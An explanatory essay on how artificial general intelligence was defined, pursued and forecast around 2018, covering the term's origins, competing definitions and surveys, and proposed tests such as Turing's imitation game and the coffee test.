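# Artificial general intelligence as seen in 2018: what it meant and how near it was thought to be

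## What was artificial general intelligence as a research goal, and where did AI stand in 2018?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability. In 2018 people disagreed about exactly what would count as AGI, but they usually contrasted it with narrow AI, which is designed for one task or one class of tasks. Practically every AI system in use that year was narrow. AGI was still only a goal, which a few laboratories and a small research community pursued openly.

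The best-known narrow system of the time played the board game Go. AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, learned from millions of examples of human play and beat the world's top player. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from scratch by playing against itself. Neither could do anything but play Go. Olga Afanasjeva, chief operating officer of the Prague company GoodAI, told Velinger (2018), in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*, that the program's abilities did not transfer easily to other domains. A general system, which nobody had in 2018, would be able to learn any job a person can, such as bookkeeping and then nursing or patent law, without engineers rebuilding it each time.

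How broad a system is doesn't determine how good it is. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but still narrow. A system could also, in principle, be general but mediocre.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in late 2017, was closer to the boundary between narrow and general AI. Earlier game programs could not be adapted to another problem without a lot of human work, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and started with only the rules. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading program, it won 155 and lost six, Scientific American reported. DeepMind trained three separate copies, one for each game, and the chess copy alone played 44 million games against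 itself, according to VentureBeat. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, called it a single system, which is fair as a description of the method. But the Go copy learned nothing from the chess copy's training, and each trained program remained about as narrow as AlphaGo.

### Where the term came from

AI researchers have pursued general intelligence since the field began. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) recounts that in the following decades, researchers made much more progress on specific tasks such as chess than on anything resembling a whole mind. Some continued to write about "human-level AI". Two groups later independently came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

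The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would destabilise any confrontation between roughly equal powers. He used the term in the abstract and defined it in the full text by whether a machine could replace a human brain in industrial or military work, adding that such a machine need not be conscious. His use was therefore more than the passing one described by Ben Goertzel, the researcher who later spread the term. Still, the paper was about weapons and international order, and no research programme grew out of it.

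The second origin is the one that mattered for the field. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is real too. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls emailing friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not especially fond of it but liked the other suggestions less. He dates the book's publication to 2005, while Bergmann and Downie date it to 2007. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

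The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used an established term, "strong AI", for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", disparaged perfectly good programs, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about minds. The philosopher John Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "AGI" referred to what a system can do, whether or not it has a mind. Goertzel conceded that the new name was also flawed, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

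A community formed around the term AGI while most AI researchers avoided the subject. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". In 2006 Goertzel and the futurist Bruce Klein organised a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, largely at Klein's expense. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel says the workshop made it clear that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, which they hid to protect their reputations. The first full conference was held at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the series has run every year since. The organisers deliberately favoured no method, so logicians, brain modellers and mathematicians of learning could share a programme.

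This history relies heavily on Goertzel's own account, and he openly says that one of his motives was to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. He also says that nobody can know how the field would have developed without the conferences. Still, AGI research seems to have been a small but recognised specialism by the late 2010s. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) treats it as a specialised area within AI, and Afanasjeva said in August 2018 that researchers on narrow AI still greatly outnumbered those on AGI.

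The community's position has changed a good deal since. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which runs the conferences, notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

### Who was pursuing it in 2018

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) provides the best count from the period. It drew on conference proceedings, journals, project websites and the press, and found 45 active projects across 30 countries. Most were in companies or universities, and most were small or medium-sized. The largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort based in Lausanne. Few had military connections, and most were doing nothing on the safety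 of AGI. Because the survey relied on public information, 45 is a minimum. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) later found many projects that the first search had missed.

DeepMind, part of Google since 2014, was the most prominent. International Business Times reported that its co-founder Demis Hassabis likened it to the Apollo programme and said its mission was to "solve intelligence" through general-purpose learning machines. The games served that mission because they offered clear rules, a score and unlimited practice.

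In April 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit research company in San Francisco, published a charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took as a sign that the company was fully committed to AGI. OpenAI said in the charter that it would try to build safe AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It called the timeline uncertain and gave no date.

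GoodAI was much smaller and named AGI as its core focus. In August 2018 it co-hosted a conference in Prague called Human-Level AI, which combined three existing meetings and whose attendees were notably optimistic. Speakers came from DeepMind, Facebook and Uber as well as from specialist firms, so the large technology companies were no longer avoiding the field. Goertzel was leading two linked efforts. OpenCog was an open-source project to combine several kinds of AI method in one system, and SingularityNET was an online marketplace where separate AI programs could sell services to one another.

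These organisations had little in common technically. Afanasjeva described speakers in Prague who variously started from neuroscience, artificial consciousness, language learning and simulated evolution. Researchers had no agreed route to AGI in 2018, and it was not obvious that the largest laboratories had the right one.

### What AI could and could not do that year

The period's optimism came mostly from deep learning, machine learning with many-layered artificial neural networks. The basic idea dated from the 1940s, but Afanasjeva explained that there was now more data, and graphics processors were now fast enough to work through it.

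Image recognition was the standard example of progress in AI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified before a US House subcommittee on 18 April 2018. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) reports that in 2012 a neural network correctly identified the objects in images about 85% of the time on a widely used test. Five years later the figure was around 98%, better than people who had tried the same test. The comparison covers one task with one set of images, so it does not show that computers could see as well as people. Clark reported similar trends in speech recognition, and techniques from 2014 onwards had brought fake images, audio and video close to photographic realism.

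The other headlines came from games. Clark told the subcommittee that OpenAI had systems able to beat human champions at Dota 2, a complicated team strategy game. This was true of one-on-one matches, but a team of five OpenAI programs lost to professionals that August.

AI was further behind in language but improving quickly. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that human raters scored their system's Chinese-to-English translations of news sentences as highly as professional translations. Longer documents, where a translator has to keep track of context, were harder. The year's more consequential work, which drew less public attention, was the release of the first widely influential pretrained language models, OpenAI's GPT in June and Google's BERT in October. Engineers first trained a network to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of ordinary text, which needs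 no human labelling. They then trained it briefly on labelled examples of a particular task, such as answering questions about a passage. What the network learned in the first stage carried over to many tasks, so a new task needed far less labelled data than before.

That was real but limited transfer, because each task still needed its own second round of training and usually its own copy of the network. Later large language models could take on new tasks without that extra training. In 2026, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued to Musser that generality arrived with language, since there is no fixed list of things one can ask a language model to do. Few people drew that conclusion from the models of 2018.

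Outside language, the clearest gap between existing systems and AGI was that the systems were poor at transferring what they had learned. Afanasjeva contrasted neural networks, which needed huge numbers of examples and a lot of computing power, with the human brain, which learns from a few cases, applies what it has learned to new situations and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. She illustrated another gap, common sense, with a robot sent to fetch something from the next room. Its owner does not want it to come through the wall, but would never think to say so. Clark, whose employer had an interest in stressing progress, also told Congress that AI systems made mistakes that seemed alien to their developers.

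AI's progress was also hard to measure. Clark complained that companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, that robotics had no standard test environments, and that few people were checking whether AI was ready for use in fields such as healthcare. Forecasters in 2018 therefore had good measurements for only a few tasks.

### How to read a forecast

Three neighbouring terms turn up constantly in the forecasts. Human-level AI (HLAI) is AI that matches people across the board; some used it as a synonym for AGI, others for the last step before it. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a survey term. In the survey that Katja Grace led, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, although other surveys set a lower bar under the same name. Superintelligence is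 AI far above the best human ability in nearly every domain. Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) traces that idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book with bringing the word to a wide audience. (The "super intelligence" that US federal agencies have had orders to write since September 2026 is just a new label for AI in general.)

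Most serious forecasts give the probability that AGI will arrive by a certain year. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2120. This forecaster's 50% year is 2060, meaning that AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. The forecaster puts 10% on the years up to 2030, 40% on the next three decades, 40% on the six decades after 2060, and 10% on everything later, including never. The 50% year is therefore not a prediction that AGI will arrive around 2060, though it is easily misread as one.

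The forecast gave even odds that AGI would not arrive by 2060, so it would not have failed if that happened. The original numbers would then imply an 80% chance (40/50) that AGI arrives by 2120. Arrival in 2029 would look worse for the forecaster, who gave only a 10% chance to anything so early, but one case is weak evidence. A second forecaster could have the same 50% year but give only a 1% chance by 2030, a tenfold difference about the near future, which is often the part that matters for policy. Someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no 50% year.

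Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, though a median does not show how widely the experts differed. When Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. The two surveys asked different people, so the later date does not show that experts had become more cautious. It may also partly reflect a harder target, because Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that can do every or almost every task that humans can do.

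## How was artificial general intelligence defined in 2018?

There was no generally accepted definition of AGI in 2018. Journalists, laboratories and the researchers who ran forecasting surveys each used their own, so the same machine could meet some definitions and fall well short of others. A forecast from that year therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster had in mind.

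### The wordings in use

The press used the simplest definition: AGI is a machine that can do any cognitive task a human can do. This resembles the description that Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel gave when they popularised the term. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, summarise that description as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Read literally, the press definition describes a machine that equals the best specialist in every field, so it would have to be able to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, as one human did. The older description is much less demanding because it covers only what people can typically do, though Morris and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle which tasks or which people count.

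OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to more than half of all tasks, hours worked or wages paid, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Morris and colleagues like the definition's focus on results and think economic value could serve as a measure. But they object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. They also object that a machine produces value only once somebody deploys it, and law or public opinion could prevent a fully capable system from being deployed. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI (Altman, 2026).

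Survey designers had to be more careful, because respondents can only forecast what the question describes. Müller and Bostrom avoided "artificial general intelligence" because they thought the term would associate their questionnaire with a particular group and its opinions. They instead coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which a machine has once it "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have explained "most" as well, since it could mean most professions or the professions that most working people have. If an economy had 100 occupations and the ten most common employed 60% of workers, a machine that mastered those ten could do most workers' jobs but only a tenth of the professions.

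*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and her co-authors, started from that wording and made it much stricter. It requires for HLMI that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", where Müller and Bostrom had asked only for equal performance in most professions. The *2016 ESPAI questions printout* from AI Impacts, Grace's research group, shows that respondents were also told to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The second instruction avoids the deployment problem in OpenAI's later definition.

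Grace and colleagues noted that less demanding definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should, other things being equal, produce earlier predicted dates. They wrongly described the HLMI question in Toby Walsh's 2017 survey, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, as almost identical to theirs. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's less demanding wording.

Some of Grace's respondents instead answered a question about full automation of labour, the point at which, for all occupations, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every occupation that way, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. But respondents expected it many decades later.

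In *High-level machine intelligence*, part of their 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe kept the HLMI label but applied it to machines that can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee dropped such labels in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay. A task is smaller than a job, so AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer.

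Their respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of these tasks "at or above the level of a typical human". At each threshold, they considered what AI systems could do collectively, even if every system was narrow. At 90% and 99%, they also considered a single broadly capable system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask about a single system at 50% because they didn't think a system that general would be able to do only half of human tasks.

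The distinction between one system and many is easy to miss in the other surveys. Grace's HLMI was meant to capture the idea of general AI, but it refers to "machines" in the plural. Read literally, it could be satisfied by ten thousand specialised programs together, even if none of them was general. Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services" describes roughly such a future.

### A formal measure of intelligence

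Legg had earlier tried to define intelligence without using people as the yardstick. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and condensed what they had in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned each part of the sentence into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

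- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes the whole history of what the agent has observed, done and received, and gives a probability for each possible next action. A program or a person can be π.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.
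- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The cap keeps the totals finite, and it means that nobody has to choose a rate at which later rewards count for less.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it.
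- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it. Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple ones by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total.

Suppose one environment has a complexity of 3 bits and another has 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001 in total. A learner that earns half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625, which is 64 times as much. This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have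 earned rewards. The crude program learns simple regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter note that even a change to the rules of chess would have made Deep Blue useless until its engineers intervened.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method exists for calculating K. To know that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, a researcher has to rule out every shorter program. Running them all is not enough, because some will still be running after any given time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever stop. One of those unfinished programs might eventually produce the right description. A researcher can therefore approximate K from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, but in general cannot confirm that no shorter one exists.

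Legg and Hutter accepted this and suggested that a practical test would try an agent on a large sample of environments and replace K with a computable substitute, such as Levin's Kt complexity, which also counts a program's running time. They defended the uncomputable version by comparing it to randomness. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, and if one defined randomness by a fixed set of checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

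The weighting is harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the definition a conscientious effort but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The environments people care about are not necessarily the simple ones. Describing a hospital ward takes a very long program, so competence there adds almost nothing to Υ. The measure also doesn't specify a human-level score. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would score, and suspected that the result might be unimpressive next to some learning algorithms. Their formula makes "general" precise and can be used to rank some simple agents, but not to determine when a machine has become an AGI.

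### A worked example

Suppose a single AI system can do 92% of the tasks that people do for pay, each as well as a typical worker and more cheaply, but fails at the other 8%. Nothing else is known about it.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Press formula | No, if any of the failures is a cognitive task | It must do any cognitive task a human can |
| OpenAI charter | Open | It equals workers on quality and beats them only on price; its autonomy is unknown |
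| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | Open | A share of tasks does not fix a share of professions |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, HLMI | No | It fails some tasks and is no better than workers at the rest |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, full automation of labour | No | At least one occupation includes a task it cannot do |
| *High-level machine intelligence* | Open | 92% may or may not be "almost all" |
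| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 50% and 90% | Yes | It passes both thresholds, and as one broad system |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 99% | No | It falls seven points short |
| Legg and Hutter | Open | The measure has no pass mark |

Whether a system meets Müller and Bostrom's definition can depend on how its failures are distributed across professions. If a system succeeds at 92% of tasks, every profession consists of 20 different tasks, and the failures are scattered at random, the chance that a given profession has no failures is 0.92 to the power of 20, or about 19%. The system could then carry out fewer than one profession in five from start to finish. If the same number of failures were concentrated in a few professions, it could carry out about nine in ten.

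Whether the system meets the charter's definition is unclear for different reasons. Doing the same work at the same quality for less money might or might not count as outperforming people. The 92% of tasks could also make up a much smaller share of economic value if the remaining 8% are the well-paid ones. The system is most likely to meet the press formula if it fails only at physical tasks, such as plumbing and roofing. Even then, one would have to know whether it can do cognitive tasks that nobody does for pay.

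Zhang and Dafoe's standard, the median human, is easier to meet than it looks. The median human cannot perform surgery, so a system only as good as a typical surgeon easily exceeds that standard. The system may only match it on tasks that almost everyone can do.

If 500 specialised programs covered the same 92% between them, instead of a single system, only the answer to Gruetzemacher's question about a broad system at 90% would clearly change from yes to no. Most people in 2018 would have called the single system something close to AGI and the 500 programs a very good set of narrow AI.

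### Where the definitions differ

Breadth and level are the two differences that people most often confuse, but they are independent. A pocket calculator is narrow but very good at arithmetic, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who counts such models as AGI, complained to Musser in 2026 that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are wondering whether a machine is conscious. Using a single term for "general and at least as good as people" was bound to cause confusion, because progress in either breadth or level is little evidence of progress in the other.

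Defining breadth means choosing which tasks count (cognitive, paid, or all of them) and how many of those the machine must manage. The last few per cent can take a long time, because the tasks left at 90% are the ones that have proved hardest to automate. The median respondent to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey expected AI systems collectively to take another 25 years to get from 90% to 99%.

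Definitions of AGI require different levels of ability, the lowest being Müller and Bostrom's typical human. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition that requires AI to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", but a definition still needs some such point. The 2018 definitions mostly left readers to decide whether "humans" meant people in general or people who know the job.

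Only the two definitions from Grace's survey include cost. A system that could do every job but cost ten times as much as a person would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition as soon as it worked. It would not meet either of Grace's until it became cheaper than a person, possibly years later. That delay matters for forecasting unemployment, though not for forecasting scientific capability.

The definitions also differ on whether they include physical work. HLMI in Grace's sense covers every task, including folding laundry and laying bricks, and Gruetzemacher's paid tasks include these too. The press formula leaves them out. OpenAI's charter is ambiguous. Much economically valuable work is manual, but Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include such work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. Robotics has tended to lag behind software, so including physical work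 could by itself change a forecast by years.

Definitions also differ on whether a machine must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. The survey definitions all concern performance, whereas the roboticist and AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, described AGI as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A machine that engineers had trained separately for ten thousand jobs could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition even if it could not learn a new job by itself. One with the abilities of a bright ten-year-old might meet Shanahan's definition but none of the survey definitions. Legg and Hutter raised the same issue by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They concluded that the answer depends on how long one is prepared to wait, and treated intelligence as the ability to adapt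 and learn as quickly as the problem allows. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, still held something like this view in 2026. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first.

### Levels instead of a finish line

The most cited attempt to clarify the definition came from Google DeepMind in 2023, when Morris and colleagues, including Legg, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and so should not require consciousness. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. A demonstrated ability should count even if nobody deploys the system, and the tests should use tasks that people value. The definition should also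 describe stages on the way to AGI rather than a single endpoint.

The result is a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. Its examples date from 2023, when the only general systems on it were at the Emerging level.

| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
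| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

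From level 2 upwards, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This addresses the objection from the expert who didn't know what a typical human was. A system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they were weaker at most other tasks.

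The older definitions are also far apart on the grid. Morris and colleagues placed Legg's and Shanahan's definitions at Competent AGI and OpenAI's two levels higher, at Exceptional AGI, although OpenAI's charter contains no percentile. They put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a tool under full human control to an independent agent. Someone could therefore build an Expert system and choose to use it only as a consultant, whereas OpenAI had included high autonomy in its definition of AGI.

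The definition was still weak on breadth, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count, whether some are compulsory and what share a system must pass. They proposed no benchmark and declined to set a rule such as 90%, saying only that the figure would probably be very high but below 100%. Elsewhere they required the stated performance on "most" cognitive tasks, which is a much weaker condition. The 92% system performs at about the 50th percentile of skilled adults, so it is a plausible Competent AGI if it can also learn new skills, but they did not decide whether 92% is enough.

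Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed graded levels of generality for AI agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had divided performance finely but treated generality as a yes-or-no property. The objection seems right, because a system that can do a third of all cognitive tasks is very different from one that can do nearly all of them, and the grid has only two columns for generality. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which classifies the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

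### Ten domains and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its more than 30 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's claims. They measure versatility and proficiency using ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

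| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2% | 4% |
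| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent and accurate recall | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people know or believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adapting and full marks on the rest, for a total of 7 out of 10.

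Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, so it could not retain what a user had told it the day before. Developers compensated with very long inputs, which let a model reread everything relevant each time. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds give an illusion of generality, and expect them to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

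A battery of human tests is open to an objection that Legg and Hutter made in 2007 to a similar proposal. Such tests assume that whoever takes them isn't relying only on special-purpose tricks for answering test questions. A computer might have only such tricks and be nearly useless for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that graders can reword items and use the best tests available at the time. The score therefore depends partly on the grader, and different people could publish different totals for the same model.

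The total can also mislead. A system could score 90% while scoring zero on memory storage and, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, and concede that weighting the areas equally is only one reasonable choice. The standard is stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests, because 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, and many graduates have not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition's precise comparison group but points out that it doesn't state whether a system must act autonomously or whether performing in response to prompts is enough.

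Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. The test awards a point for a sense of rhythm, for example, which few jobs require. The 92% system's score therefore does not show how much work it could automate. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more cheaply than people. That is close to what Grace's respondents forecast as HLMI, so an AGI score of 100% would not by itself show that HLMI had arrived.

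## How could anyone tell that a system had reached it?

None of the definitions in use in 2018 came with a test that a researcher could run. Legg and Hutter's formula is exact, but nobody can calculate it, and the survey definitions didn't include a way to check whether a system met them. People instead had four older proposals: Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, the robot college student test and the employment test.

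IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes two ways a test of intelligence can mislead. The test taker may have found a shortcut, like Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues. Or it may do badly only because the procedure is unfamiliar. Tests of language models have since misled in both ways.

### Turing's imitation game

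Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950. In its usual modern form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance. Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, although people often quote the figure as the pass mark.

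The best-known result came in 2025 from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego. Their judges talked to a person and a model at the same time, then chose which one they thought was human. When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it over the real person in 73% of games. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instruction, in 56%. UC San Diego reports that performance dropped sharply without a persona.

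A perfect imitation would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, which means that judges did notice a difference between it and the person but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The two weakest systems in the study were ELIZA, which scored 23%, and GPT-4o, which scored 21%. ELIZA is a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's sentences back into questions, while GPT-4o could write software, so the score depends much more on the quality of the impersonation than on what the system can do.

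Later results vary with the format:

- In Finland, judges ended 36 games with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong ones and three undecided, according to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). The researchers had predicted in advance that Finnish language and culture would give the model away. The sample is small, though: 17 out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 67%.
- In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people told AI systems from humans with 72% accuracy. The AI systems wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, but accuracy was about the same for the wordier and the terser models.
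- Speech is harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best English-speaking system for a human 38% of the time, and real speakers 87% of the time.

A machine could pass Turing's test and still be unable to learn a trade or finish a week's work. A capable machine would also have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since multiplying two ten-digit numbers instantly would show that it was not a person.

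### Coffee, college and a job

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which a machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The robot has to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee maker it may never have seen, search the cupboards for coffee and filters, and pour water without spilling it. Factory robots avoid nearly all of these difficulties because engineers arrange their surroundings for them.

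In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from their training data. The robots coped, although they made mistakes and the chores were simpler than brewing coffee. GPT-6 Astra's published results are of little help because the evaluations listed by the AGI Society, which cover reasoning, browsing, software engineering and professional work, all take place on a computer. Even a clear pass on the coffee test would not settle whether a system was generally intelligent, because a company could build a robot that was superb in kitchens and useless elsewhere. Failing would not settle it either, since a paralysed mathematician would fail despite having general intelligence.

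Goertzel's robot college student test is broader. A machine has to enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree. The best evidence so far is that current models can solve doctoral-level exam problems, but this is weaker than it sounds because a student is supposed to learn the subject during the course, whereas a language model has usually been trained on the textbooks beforehand. A student also has to remember in the third year what they learned in the first, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment. A degree also covers only one subject, and most adults who have ever lived never took one.

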